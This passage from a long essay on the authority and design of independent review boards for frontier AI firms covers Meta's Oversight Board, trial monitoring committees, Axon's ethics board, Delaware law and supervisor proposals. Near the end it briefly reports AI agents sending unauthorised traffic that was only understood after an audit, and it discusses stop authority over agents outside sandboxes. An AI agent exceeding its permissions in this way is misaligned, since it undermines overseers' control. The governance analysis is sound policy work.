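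When evidence is too dangerous to publish, like some of the material redacted from evaluators' reports, a board could only partly meet the publicity requirement. It could still describe how close the model came to failing the criteria, and a second body with access to the evidence could confirm that the board's public reasons were its real ones.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, also wants people to receive reasons, but his subject is perceived legitimacy. He argues that good performance doesn't make people accept power, and cites social media companies, which gave billions of people new ways to speak and still faced a revolt over who had put them in charge. Abiri proposes three principles for making AI governance more acceptable:

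- Integration means making the rules in institutions that a political community already recognises, such as legislatures and regulators.
- Familiarity means explaining the rules in forms people know how to use, with plain language, stable terms and a public log of changes.
- Contestation means offering an impartial second look, with deadlines, reasons and a remedy if the first decision was wrong.

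Contestation would probably be the easiest of these for a review board to add. A company could ask different board members to reconsider a ban, and an outside group could ask them to reconsider an approval. Integration is harder because a company can't provide it alone.

Abiri draws partly on a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), which found that legal form made policies, including online censorship, seem more legitimate even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect. A board could therefore win acceptance with an impressive rulebook and formal hearings that changed nothing. Abiri calls this "legitimacy-washing" and warns that it can backfire once people realise the procedures are for show.

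### Whether accountability creates authority

A safety team at one of OpenAI's competitors could satisfy all seven of Bovens's elements by explaining its judgments to a panel of outsiders who could dismiss careless members of the team. The team would still have no authority to forbid OpenAI's releases, because nobody assigned it that decision.

The forum that a board answers to needs authority too. Under Grant and Keohane's definition, accountability presupposes that people generally recognise one party's right to exercise power and the other's right to call it to account. If a board's authority came from answering to a forum, the forum's own authority would still need a source. A second forum could supervise the first, but its authority would need a source too. At some point, the authority has to rest on something other than accountability, such as an election or a grant of power.

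Buchanan and Keohane also base the right to rule on more than accountability, starting with the good that an institution does. If people can get that good only by treating the institution's rules as binding, they have a reason to follow a rule whatever they think of it. Their other criteria mostly rule out objections and show that the institution can correct itself.

Accountability still affects how much authority a board has, because it is one of the main ways people can find out whether the board is reliable, as Raz required.

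Accountability can also make a board more reliable. In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people had to justify their judgments to others. People tended to think more self-critically if they knew from the start that they would face a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know, and which cared about accuracy and how they had reached their conclusions. People who knew what the audience wanted often just agreed with it, and those who had already committed themselves tended to defend what they had done. These were mostly laboratory studies, but they suggest that a board would do better to answer to an informed forum with no stake in a particular release than to a chief executive who obviously wants it approved.

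Accountability mostly helps a board keep and deserve authority that it got from somewhere else. Meta's Oversight Board is the best existing test of how far accountability can do this at a technology company, because it has had years to build a public record while depending on Meta for its power.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, announced the board in 2018, after scandals over users' data and the company's failure to control hate speech in Myanmar. The board chose its first cases in October 2020. It reviews Meta's decisions to remove or leave up posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and judges them against the company's rules and international human rights law. The board has no direct control over these platforms and depends on Meta's staff to carry out its orders, such as restoring a post.

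Meta promised in the board's charter to obey rulings on individual posts unless doing so could break the law. The board can also recommend changes to the company's policies, which Meta may reject but must answer in public within 60 days. In 2023, for example, the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents. Meta removed the video but declined the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months.

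Facebook (now Meta) chose the Oversight Board's first four co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other original members. The board now selects new members, whom the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint. Members serve three-year terms, and the trustees can't remove them for how they decide cases. Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. The trust is irrevocable, so the company can't respond to a decision it dislikes by taking back money it has already committed. But according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the money fully covers operations only up to 2027, and Meta can decide whether to provide more after that.

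The board also depends on Meta for information. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company refused to answer seven. Later that year, a whistleblower revealed details of "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users extra reviews before Facebook removed their posts. The whistleblower provided the kind of outside help that Buchanan and Keohane have in mind. The board said that Facebook hadn't been fully forthcoming about the system. Once the story was public, the board investigated and made 32 recommendations. Meta reported that the time it took to resolve 90% of the cases in the cross-check queues fell by 96%.

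### Counting the recommendations Meta followed

The Oversight Board reports that Meta has implemented 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by board members Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos (2026), gives roughly the same figure for the share Meta has adopted "either whole or in part", so the percentage doesn't show how many recommendations Meta followed completely. The board's staff track implementation with their own method, which requires proof from Meta, and publish the results.

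Meta's most recent summary, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Louise Turner, 2026), doesn't give a percentage. It reports that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by 31 December 2025. A response can be a refusal, so this number measures whether Meta kept its promise to reply. In its replies, Meta has distinguished between recommendations it will implement fully, those it will implement in part, those whose feasibility it is still assessing, work it says it already does, and those on which it will take no further action. Counting "work Meta already does" as a success gives a higher figure than counting only changes that the board caused.

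Even a perfect count would have the same weakness as the NTSB's acceptance rate, since the board may recommend what it expects Meta to accept. Effects on users are better evidence. After the board argued that an Iranian protest slogan usually translated as "death to Khamenei" was political speech in that context, Meta allowed it during the protests, and the number of Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. The protests themselves might have caused some of that increase, but Meta did reverse a specific policy after the board's ruling. Meta has been less willing to reveal how often it makes mistakes, and it didn't provide the regular data the board asked it to publish on the accuracy of its rules against violence and incitement.

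### The policy change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, replace it with notes written by users, and loosen its rules on hateful conduct. It made these changes without consulting the Oversight Board, and critics called on the board's members to resign.

In its first reply, the board welcomed a new approach to fact-checking and said it wanted to work with Meta on the details. It was much more critical in April 2025, when it ruled on posts that the new rules affected. It said Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and asked the company to assess their effects on human rights.

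The case for resigning was that members who stayed would make Meta look accountable for decisions it had made alone. The case for staying was that users would otherwise lose the only outsiders who could overrule the company on their posts. Both arguments are reasonable, and the choice depends on how much good the individual rulings do.

Meta didn't break its promises to the board, because the board had never had a right to approve new policies. By January 2025, the board had spent four years publishing reasons, inviting public comments and tracking what Meta did with its advice, but this had not extended its authority beyond the decisions Meta had chosen to give it. That is a problem for the view that accountability creates authority. Abiri makes the related point that court-like bodies at private companies can make the way a company uses its power more acceptable, but can't show why the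 company should have that power.

Meta did involve the board later. In the second half of 2025, according to Turner, the board agreed to give an advisory opinion on extending the user-written notes to other countries and, for the first time, to review Meta's approach to disabling accounts. Public criticism may have helped cause this. But on the notes, Meta was asking for advice on how to expand a system it had already chosen.

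### What the board's members propose for AI

Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies should set up similar bodies before a catastrophe rather than after one. They agree that governments should legislate, but expect laws to lag behind the technology. Their proposal has three main parts:

- Independence: the board makes some binding decisions, controls its own membership, draws members from many countries, and has money that the company can't take back.
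- External standards: the board applies rules that the company can't change when they become inconvenient. These could be the company's own prior commitments or human rights law.
- Published decisions: everyone can see what the board decided, how it did so, and how the company responded.

They also want members to serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause, and they want the board to have a defined remit and a duty to act. The duty to act would fill a gap. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its Safety and Security Committee took part in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. If the committee had to publish a decision on every major model, outsiders could at least see when it had failed in that duty.

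By these criteria, Anthropic's trust does poorly on openness. Yoshino and Lemos object that its agreement is unpublished and that shareholders' powers to override the trust are unclear. They also object to the trustees' one-year terms, but these matter less because the company doesn't decide who is reappointed.

An oversight board like Meta's would need some changes to work for AI. A single post is usually worth almost nothing to Meta, so it gave up very little by agreeing to obey rulings on posts. A frontier model may be worth billions of dollars, so its developer would be under far more pressure to ignore an unfavorable ruling. Meta's board also takes up to 30 days to decide an urgent case. If an AI board took as long, a company would have to submit a model well before its planned release.

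Human rights law might also give an AI board less guidance than it gives Meta's Oversight Board. The law has a long record of cases on when governments may restrict speech, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to accept a 1% chance that a model will help with a serious cyberattack. An AI board would probably have to rely on thresholds that the company had committed to in advance or that a regulator had set.

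An AI oversight board would have an easier job than Meta's board in one respect, because a large AI company releases only a few major models a year and the board could review all of them. Meta's users post billions of items a day, and its board has decided a little over 200 cases, so it can only hope that its reasoning is applied to the rest.

The Oversight Board's members have an interest in this because they would like more companies to use the board. The board calls itself well positioned to work with "a range of global companies" on disputes over speech, and Turner expects it to become a resource for the wider industry. When the board published its five-year report, no other social media platform had signed up. A board with several paying companies would depend less on any one of them, which would help once Meta's current funding runs out. But a company that joined voluntarily could leave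 after an expensive ruling and find a more lenient reviewer, unless a law required it to stay.

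## Authority based on duties

An AI company can walk away from an oversight board that it joined voluntarily, but it can't walk away from its duty not to harm strangers. If a board's authority came from duties like that one, the company couldn't end it by changing its mind. This idea covers three different claims:

- The board has authority because it owes protection to the people at risk, so it may give the orders that protection requires.
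- The company must heed the board because the company exposes strangers to danger.
- The board's members have duties that limit how they use their position, for example by forbidding them to favour a competitor.

The claim about members is hard to deny, but it depends on their already having a position to misuse. The claims about the board and the company are supposed to explain why anyone should follow the board.

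### The fiduciary theory of public authority

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, a lawyer or a child's guardian, manages another person's affairs and must do so for that person's benefit. Leib and Galoob, in *Fiduciary Political Theory*, give three signs of such a relationship: the fiduciary has discretion, the other person has to trust the fiduciary, and that person is vulnerable to abuse. The law then imposes duties of loyalty and care on the fiduciary.

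The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent think that states are fiduciaries too. They set out the basic structure in Opinio Juris' *A Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens* (2009), an article about the rules of international law that no state may break. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A state has discretionary power over people's most important interests, and most of them never agreed to it.
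2. Nobody may hold such power over other people simply for their own ends.
3. So the state's power is justified only if the state holds it for the people under it.

Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016) argue in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* that a state is legitimate only if its actions can always be understood as taken on behalf of everyone subject to its power. An advantage of this theory is that it doesn't require anyone's consent, just as a guardian's authority doesn't require the child's consent.

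A review board could try to pass the same test. If it approved a model that is good at finding flaws in software, it would have to be able to justify the approval to a hospital that criminals might attack with the model. It could perhaps argue that the hospital's own staff could use the model to find and fix the flaws first, but it could not justify the approval by citing the company's revenue.

Fiduciary theorists disagree about whether a board member's motives matter. Suppose a member votes to forbid a dangerous release only because he hates the chief executive. Leib and Galoob think fiduciaries must act for the right reasons, so he would breach his duty even though he voted correctly. Criddle and Fox-Decent think only the public justification matters, not the decision-maker's private motives. Their view is much easier to apply to a board, because outsiders can read the board's stated reasons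 but can't tell what privately motivated its members. Leib and Galoob also think fiduciaries must keep looking for new information about the interests they serve. That requirement suits AI well, since people often discover what a model can do months after its release.

None of this shows that a board may give orders. A bodyguard has a duty to protect a client, but can't order everyone else out of a restaurant. Raz's account has a similar gap, because it doesn't explain what gives an authority standing to impose duties. In *Fiduciary Authority and the Service Conception*, Fox-Decent (2014) tries to fill that gap by arguing that the standing comes from a fiduciary relationship between the authority and the people it directs.

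This reply works better for states than for review boards. Fox-Decent describes the state as an agent of necessity, because someone has to guarantee everyone's freedom under law and private citizens can't do it alone. A particular review board is rarely necessary in this sense. If a competitor's safety team promised to protect the hospital's patients, it would then have a duty to them, but OpenAI still wouldn't have to obey it.

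### Why imposing risk creates a duty to be checked

The company's own duties are a more promising start, because the company is the one that endangers the hospital. It is like a driver, who has to take reasonable care not to hit pedestrians. It isn't the hospital's fiduciary, because it doesn't manage the hospital's affairs.

An AI company with a launch date is a poor judge of whether its models are safe, just as a driver who really wants to get home is a poor judge of whether the brakes are. Reasonable care includes having the brakes checked, and the company arguably has a similar duty to let someone competent and disinterested examine its models. But drivers can choose their mechanic, and the company's duty likewise doesn't require it to use METR rather than Apollo Research, or to give either of them a veto.

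The duty restricts what the company may do after a bad result. A driver whose mechanic says the brakes are failing may get a second opinion, but may not ignore the first because it is inconvenient. If a board finds that a model is dangerous, the company needs evidence of its safety at least as good as the board's evidence before going ahead, and that evidence should come from someone who doesn't profit from the launch. A board's findings therefore have considerable weight, though less than an order would.

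### Waldron's natural duty to support just institutions

The duty to be checked leaves open who should do the checking. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has an argument that could settle this without anyone's promise. Developing an idea of John Rawls's, Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, argues that people have a *natural duty* to support just institutions, meaning a duty that doesn't depend on anything they have agreed to:

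1. People must pursue justice, whether or not they feel like it.
2. If they pursue it separately, they will disagree about what it requires, and their disagreements may turn violent.
3. An institution can settle these disagreements, but rival institutions would only bring the conflict back.
4. So people must support an institution that is just, effective and identifiable as the one for the job.

Waldron uses "legitimacy" for the last of these conditions, which requires a good reason to recognise this organisation rather than its rivals, such as its popular support or the mere fact that it is already in charge.

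People's duties to an institution depend on whether its job includes settling their claims. New Zealanders have to accept the rulings of New Zealand's courts, while most French people only have to avoid undermining them. In 1985, French agents blew up the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour, and French officials obstructed the investigation. The agents and officials had never consented to New Zealand's laws, but Waldron thinks they still had a duty not to sabotage a fair system of justice. By the same reasoning, a cloud computing company that helped an AI developer hide test results from a review board would do wrong, even if it had no agreement with the board.

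The philosopher A. John Simmons had already objected to Rawls's version of the theory. He imagined a group in Montana that founds an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, runs it fairly, and sends him a bill for his dues. He thought he would owe nothing, because people can't force an institution on him merely by making it just. Waldron replies that the Institute spends its money fairly but doesn't do anything that justice demands. If it housed homeless people who were entitled to more help than they got, and nobody else was doing so, then perhaps philosophers would have to pay, though he admits that this conclusion is uncomfortable.

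An AI review board has a better case than the Institute, because justice plausibly demands protecting strangers from attacks. It does worse on Waldron's other conditions. Few boards are effective against a company that wants to ignore them, and none is the obvious choice for the job. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo and OpenAI's own committee all assess some of OpenAI's models. A law or a company charter could designate one of them, but then its authority would depend on delegation again.

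*Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* (2007) objects that Waldron confuses the duty of justice with the duty not to harm. This seems right about the French officials, who did wrong by interfering but hadn't disobeyed anyone they had to obey. An AI company's duty not to harm people could also explain, without reference to a board, why it shouldn't release a dangerous model. Pomona College's *Philosophy 33*, a set of course notes, suggests that Simmons could call the theory circular, because states write the rules they then claim a right to administer. A self-appointed board that wrote its own definition of a dangerous model would be open to the same objection.

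### What Delaware's directors have to do

Courts can enforce the duties of company directors, so these duties are firmer than the ones the philosophers describe. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both Delaware corporations. Under Delaware law, directors have a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Judges seldom second-guess directors who were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith.

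Directors also have a duty to monitor the company. It comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a lawsuit over a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of rewarding doctors for referrals. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that reports of serious problems reach them. Delaware's Supreme Court later treated this duty as part of the duty of loyalty. Directors breach it if they don't try to set up a reporting system, or set one up and consciously ignore it.

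For years almost nobody won on this theory. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and managers hadn't told the directors about worrying test results. The court called food safety "mission critical" because the company only made ice cream. Model safety is presumably just as central to a company that mainly sells AI models.

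The law requires directors to pay attention to a warning, but not to follow it. If evaluators told an AI company's directors that a model due for release next week could break into hospital networks, the directors would have to read the report, question the managers, find out whether anyone had fixed the problem, and record what they did. They couldn't knowingly allow a release that would break the law, however profitable it was. But if the release was legal, they could consider the evidence carefully and then reject the evaluators' advice.

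The SolarWinds case shows how much discretion directors' duties leave them. In 2020, hackers used the company's software to break into its customers' systems, including those of US government agencies. A Delaware judge dismissed a stockholder claim against the directors in 2022. He accepted that cybersecurity was vital to the business but found that the stockholders hadn't shown that the directors acted in bad faith or let the company break the law. Directors who released a dangerous but legal model could probably defend themselves in the same way.

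They would also owe these duties to the company and its stockholders, not to the hospital. In the Blue Bell case, a stockholder sued on the company's behalf for the harm to the company, while the families of the people who died had to rely on other law.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. Delaware's statute requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The directors can therefore delay a model for a hospital's sake without claiming that the delay will be profitable. But the hospital can't sue them for giving its interests too little weight. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, and only stockholders can sue over the balance. Those stockholders need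 to hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's directors face a more practical threat from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could replace most of them.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is different because it belongs to a nonprofit. In *Fiduciary Governance*, Miller and Gold discuss fiduciaries who serve a purpose rather than particular people, such as the directors of a charity. No stockholder can demand higher profits from these directors, and state attorneys general can sue them if they abandon the charity's purpose. The hospital can't sue them either, but it could complain to an attorney general.

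### Committees that watch over clinical trials

Many drug trials have a *data monitoring committee*, usually a few outside doctors and statisticians, whose main duty is to the participants. In these trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo, since knowing could bias the results. They might therefore not notice if the drug was killing people, so the committee compares the two groups while the trial is still running. It recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor, the company or public body responsible for the trial, decides.

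The Women's Health Initiative was a set of large American studies sponsored by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. In one of them, 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 took either a combination of oestrogen and progestin or a placebo. Many doctors expected the hormones to prevent heart disease. Before looking at the results, the researchers set boundaries for stopping the study early. These were stricter than an ordinary significance test, because checking the data every six months makes it easier to mistake chance for a real effect.

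In autumn 1999, the committee noticed slightly more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots among the women taking hormones. The numbers hadn't crossed a boundary, so the trial continued, but the committee had participants informed of this in 2000 and 2001. It met for the tenth interim analysis on 31 May 2002. The test statistic for breast cancer had reached −3.19, past the boundary of −2.32, and a combined index of serious outcomes also pointed towards harm. By then the women had been in the trial for 5.2 years on average.

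| Outcome | Difference per 10,000 women taking hormones for a year |
|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 7 more cases |
| Stroke | 8 more cases |
| Blood clot in the lung | 8 more cases |
| Invasive breast cancer | 8 more cases |
| Colorectal cancer | 6 fewer cases |
| Hip fracture | 5 fewer cases |

The committee recommended stopping, and the institute agreed. On 9 July the institute announced that the women should stop taking the pills, about three years ahead of schedule. The risk to each woman was small, but the women were healthy and the drug was supposed to prevent disease.

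The sponsor makes the decision. In late 2003, the committee for a companion trial of oestrogen alone couldn't agree on whether to stop it. The National Institutes of Health stopped the trial anyway in early 2004, mainly because of an increased risk of stroke.

A public institute has no product to protect, so Pfizer's behaviour in 2006 is better evidence about private companies. Pfizer had spent roughly $800 million on the heart drug torcetrapib. On 2 December, two days after Pfizer's chief executive praised the drug to investors, the monitoring committee told the company that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer stopped the trial that day and abandoned the drug.

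The committee could not have forced Pfizer to stop giving patients the drug, but Pfizer would have found it very hard to refuse. If it had continued after experts told it about the deaths, regulators and courts would eventually have asked why. The committee also had evidence that Pfizer's managers hadn't seen. By contrast, an AI company usually knows its test results before its oversight board does, and can form its own opinion of them first.

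A clinical trial's monitoring committee has a strong duty to the participants, but it gets its role from the sponsor, which appoints it and gives it the data. Unlike the participants, who agreed to join the trial and can leave it, a hospital never agreed to the release of a frontier model and cannot withdraw from it. The duty to protect the hospital is therefore at least as strong, but that duty doesn't put any particular board in charge.

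### What members should do when a company ignores them

When a company goes ahead despite the objections of board members who can't stop it, their mildest response is to put their dissent on the record. Under Delaware's corporate statute, a director who opposed an unlawful dividend can avoid liability for it by having the dissent entered in the minutes. A written dissent from an AI oversight board would make it harder for executives to claim later that nobody had warned them.

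Going public is a more serious step, since members have often promised confidentiality and the company may tell them less in future. It is most justified when other people are relying on a false statement. On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring committee had seen newer data, and wrote to the company and to US health officials that the figure was out of date and could mislead people. The officials made the committee's concern public within a day, and AstraZeneca soon published a revised figure of 76%. Because the committee could complain to a public body, its members did not have to go public themselves.

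Resignation is the most drastic response, and it can itself be a failure of duty. In 2013, the Delaware judge Leo Strine considered the conduct of Puda Coal's independent directors, who had discovered that the chairman had taken the company's main business for himself. They resigned, leaving the company under his control. Strine said that leaving in those circumstances might be a breach of their duties. Advisers don't owe a company the same duties as its directors, but they can abandon people in the same way if nobody else can object.

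### The resignations from Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser weapons and body cameras, mostly for the police. Its AI Ethics Board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers could only give advice, but Axon had followed some of it. In 2019, Axon announced that it would not put facial recognition on its body cameras, according to Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*. The company also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

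In 2021, Axon told its ethics board about a plan for drones that carried Tasers. The board considered the plan for more than a year, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), and voted 8–4 in May 2022 against even a small pilot study. The study would have covered only situations where a drone might save a police officer from having to fire a gun. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified what controls a pilot would need.

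A gunman then killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced that it would develop armed drones to station in schools and other public places, along with surveillance cameras. The board had never considered this use, and its members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Nine of them resigned, and Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) gives their reasons. They had accepted that they were only advisers, and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time the company had also bypassed its commitment to consult them, and its plan relied on the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years.

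Axon quickly said it had paused the project (Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone*, 2022). Its chief executive, Rick Smith, regretted that members had left before the company could address their technical questions. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, answered that there was no emergency, since Axon needed a couple of years to build anything. He said Smith's call for public dialogue was "really just jumping over the head of the board" (Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*).

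Axon paused the plan within days of the protest, which the vote had not made it do, although the plan was so unpopular that Axon might have paused it anyway. The effect also faded. When the former members published their full reasons in January 2023, they wrote that Axon was still pursuing the idea (Policing Project). Later that year, Axon bought a company that makes drones for the military. In December 2025, according to the Associated Press, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, which Axon had given up because the board advised it to.

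The members lost what their statement describes as an "unparalleled view" of police technology companies' plans, which had let them warn legislators and the public early. Nobody can tell whether they would have stopped the later projects if they had stayed. They could use the threat of a mass resignation only once, and the people who left were presumably those most willing to object.

The Axon advisers who resigned had a good case for leaving. Advisers who lose an argument can try again next time, but Axon had announced its most controversial product without asking them about it. If they had stayed, the public might have assumed that somebody independent was checking the drones. They also gave up less power than members of Meta's Oversight Board would have by resigning in January 2025, as some critics wanted, because Meta's board could still overrule the company on individual posts.

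## How to design a review board with delegated responsibilities

Axon had promised to consult its ethics board, but apparently nobody had agreed what would happen if it didn't. A written charter could have specified which products needed a vote, how long the company had to wait for one, and who could overrule the board, though it couldn't have made Axon share the board's view of armed drones.

### Five design questions

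*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides board design into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides, and what resources it has. The paper examines how each choice affects the board's ability to reduce risk. These choices also affect the board's claim to authority, and a choice that strengthens one ground for that authority often weakens another.

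A board's responsibilities might include advising directors, overseeing releases, reviewing risk assessments, interpreting the company's ethical principles or hearing from whistleblowers. A narrow job strengthens the claim from delegation, because anyone can check whether the board kept to it. It also strengthens the claim from merit, because it is easier to find people who can judge whether a model could break into a hospital's network than people who can judge whether it is good for society. But a board that considers only cyberattacks can't claim to represent people who worry about other harms, and the company may cite the board's approval as though it covered everything.

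A board's legal form determines who can dismiss it. Executives can dismiss an internal board made up of employees, so it is accountable mainly to them. But its members can learn a lot by talking to colleagues, which may improve their judgment. An external board, which is a separate organisation with a contract, is more independent but has to rely on what the company shows it. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company that breaks such a contract faces at worst a contractual liability, which it might treat as one more cost of a launch. Rights that come from a company's charter or a special class of shares, like those of Anthropic's trust, are usually easier to enforce.

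Few companies had gone that far by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 AI companies and found that only three had a committee of directors overseeing risk. In most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over releases. Anthropic's trust was the only clear oversight body outside a board of directors. Under the assessed policy, the trust received each decision to deploy a model, with the supporting reports, before deployment, so it had a right to information about releases but no direct power over them. The assessment covers company policies at one point in time, and the signatories of the White House Accord have since promised board committees of their own.

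Choosing members usually means trading expertise against representation. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain et al., 2026), a paper on military uses of AI research, calls for people from communities under surveillance to have votes equal to those of technical experts. This would help a board justify an approval to the people who bear the risk, but some members would vote on technical questions they couldn't check. Boards of professionals can have the same problem. HHS, the US health department, found that the members at one research review board's meetings lacked the background to review the research before them. One solution is to have the technical members report what a model can do, and then let the whole board vote on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

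If a board's decisions are binding, the delegation is worth more, but the board's other grounds for authority have to be stronger. A company can ignore an adviser with a doubtful mandate, but members who can stop a release have to show who gave them that power and whom they answer to. The board also needs workable procedures, since a very high quorum can keep it from deciding anything, and it can't respond to an emergency if it meets only when the company asks. Meta's Oversight Board gives its members at least eight weeks' notice of meetings in person but only two days' notice of remote ones, so an AI board would probably have to meet remotely in an emergency.

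A board also needs independent funding and reliable information. Meta's board had a budget of about $20 million a year from its trust. A company that pays its board directly can punish unwelcome decisions, which makes the board accountable to the company it oversees. Schuett and colleagues thought state funding implausible, but METR now gets some of its money from public bodies. Schuett and colleagues also expect managers' reports to be too positive and whistleblowers' reports perhaps too negative, and think internal auditors and outside assurance firms are likely to be the most objective. Cross-checking these sources takes time, and much of the board's work will duplicate what someone else has done. They accept this because it adds a layer of defence.

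### Named owners, a supervisor and two clocks

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recommends having identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while stopping it still makes a difference, and who must answer for failing to do so. The paper calls this combination control, but it is closer to decision power than to direct control, because the paper assumes that engineers can shut the system down.

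The first proposed measure is to name an owner for every consequential decision. Before anyone acts on the decision, the company records who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. It later adds what happened. The record also covers earlier choices, such as classifying an incident as minor, because these can make a release hard to avoid. The public sees a summary that leaves out the names of people who objected, so that a junior engineer can object safely. An outside supervisor sees the full record, including those names.

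If harm follows, reviewers should ask whether the owner disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not only how things turned out. Otherwise decision-makers may avoid risky decisions, like surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing very sick patients.

AI agents need owners too, because an agent can keep running after the person who set it up has moved on. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give each agent an owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, though they treat the figure as rough. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

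The second measure is the supervisor. It would have an embedded evaluator's access along with independent funding and stop authority over a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox

A concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to its directors, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to order a stop wouldn't report to the chief executive. All participating companies would pay into a pooled fund that the independent body runs, so none would pay its own supervisor directly.

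That body doesn't exist yet. Under the proposal, it would have five to seven members serving fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No contributor could provide more than 20% of its funding, so it would need at least five contributors. It could only judge companies' published answers about who holds control, and could not evaluate models. That limit doesn't fit well with its place at the top of the escalation path, where it would have to settle disputes about whether a particular model is safe enough. To settle them, it would need technical staff and a wider mandate.

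The third measure is to publish two times for each new generation of models: how long the company took to build it, and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review specified in advance. Suppose one model takes 120 days to build and 60 to check, and its successor takes 60 to build and 90 to check. The company may then start a third model before anyone has answered the open questions about the second, a backlog that Rosenbacke and colleagues call review debt. They would therefore require each company to publish a rule about what it must finish before taking the next step. A longer review time doesn't show that the successor is dangerous, and they accept that no particular ratio marks a loss of control. OpenAI had a similar lag in 2026, when its engineers saw some of its agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood the wider significance only after an audit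 in July.

### Publication, contract, law

Rosenbacke and colleagues would introduce all this in three stages. A company would first publish its decision records, the two times and a map of who holds which powers. It can do this without anyone's agreement and without revealing what its models can do. A contract would then give the supervisor its stop authority. Legislation would follow, because a company facing a stop on years of work could leave the contract, restructure, or move the work abroad. Bank supervision in New York developed in a similar order. The banks' clearing house examined its members and expelled those that failed, and statute later took over.

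The main objection is that a binding stop penalises the first company to accept it. If one company halts a training run and its competitors continue, it may lose its position without making anyone safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this, and propose that the stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, as many treaties do. That removes the penalty for signing early, but a signatory could still have to stop while a company outside the agreement continues, and the last company needed to reach the number could demand weaker terms.

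The objection is weaker for releases than for training. OpenAI has already accepted a committee that can block its releases, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. It evidently found the potential disadvantage acceptable, though the committee isn't known to have overruled management.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The supervisor would depend on the company for access and for help understanding what it sees. Large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. A public map of who holds each power would also show outsiders whom to pressure. Decision records don't help when a system acts faster than people can respond.

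Their main support is a list of fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine. They say almost every one began as a single rule. They chose the list themselves and call it illustrative, so it is weak evidence that the same approach would work for AI. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, which is a reason for some caution about the case for record-keeping but has little bearing on the case for stop authority.

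### What an auditor has to see

A supervisor or board also needs to know how far to trust the evidence it receives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be and what access that confidence requires.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
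| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, plus a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
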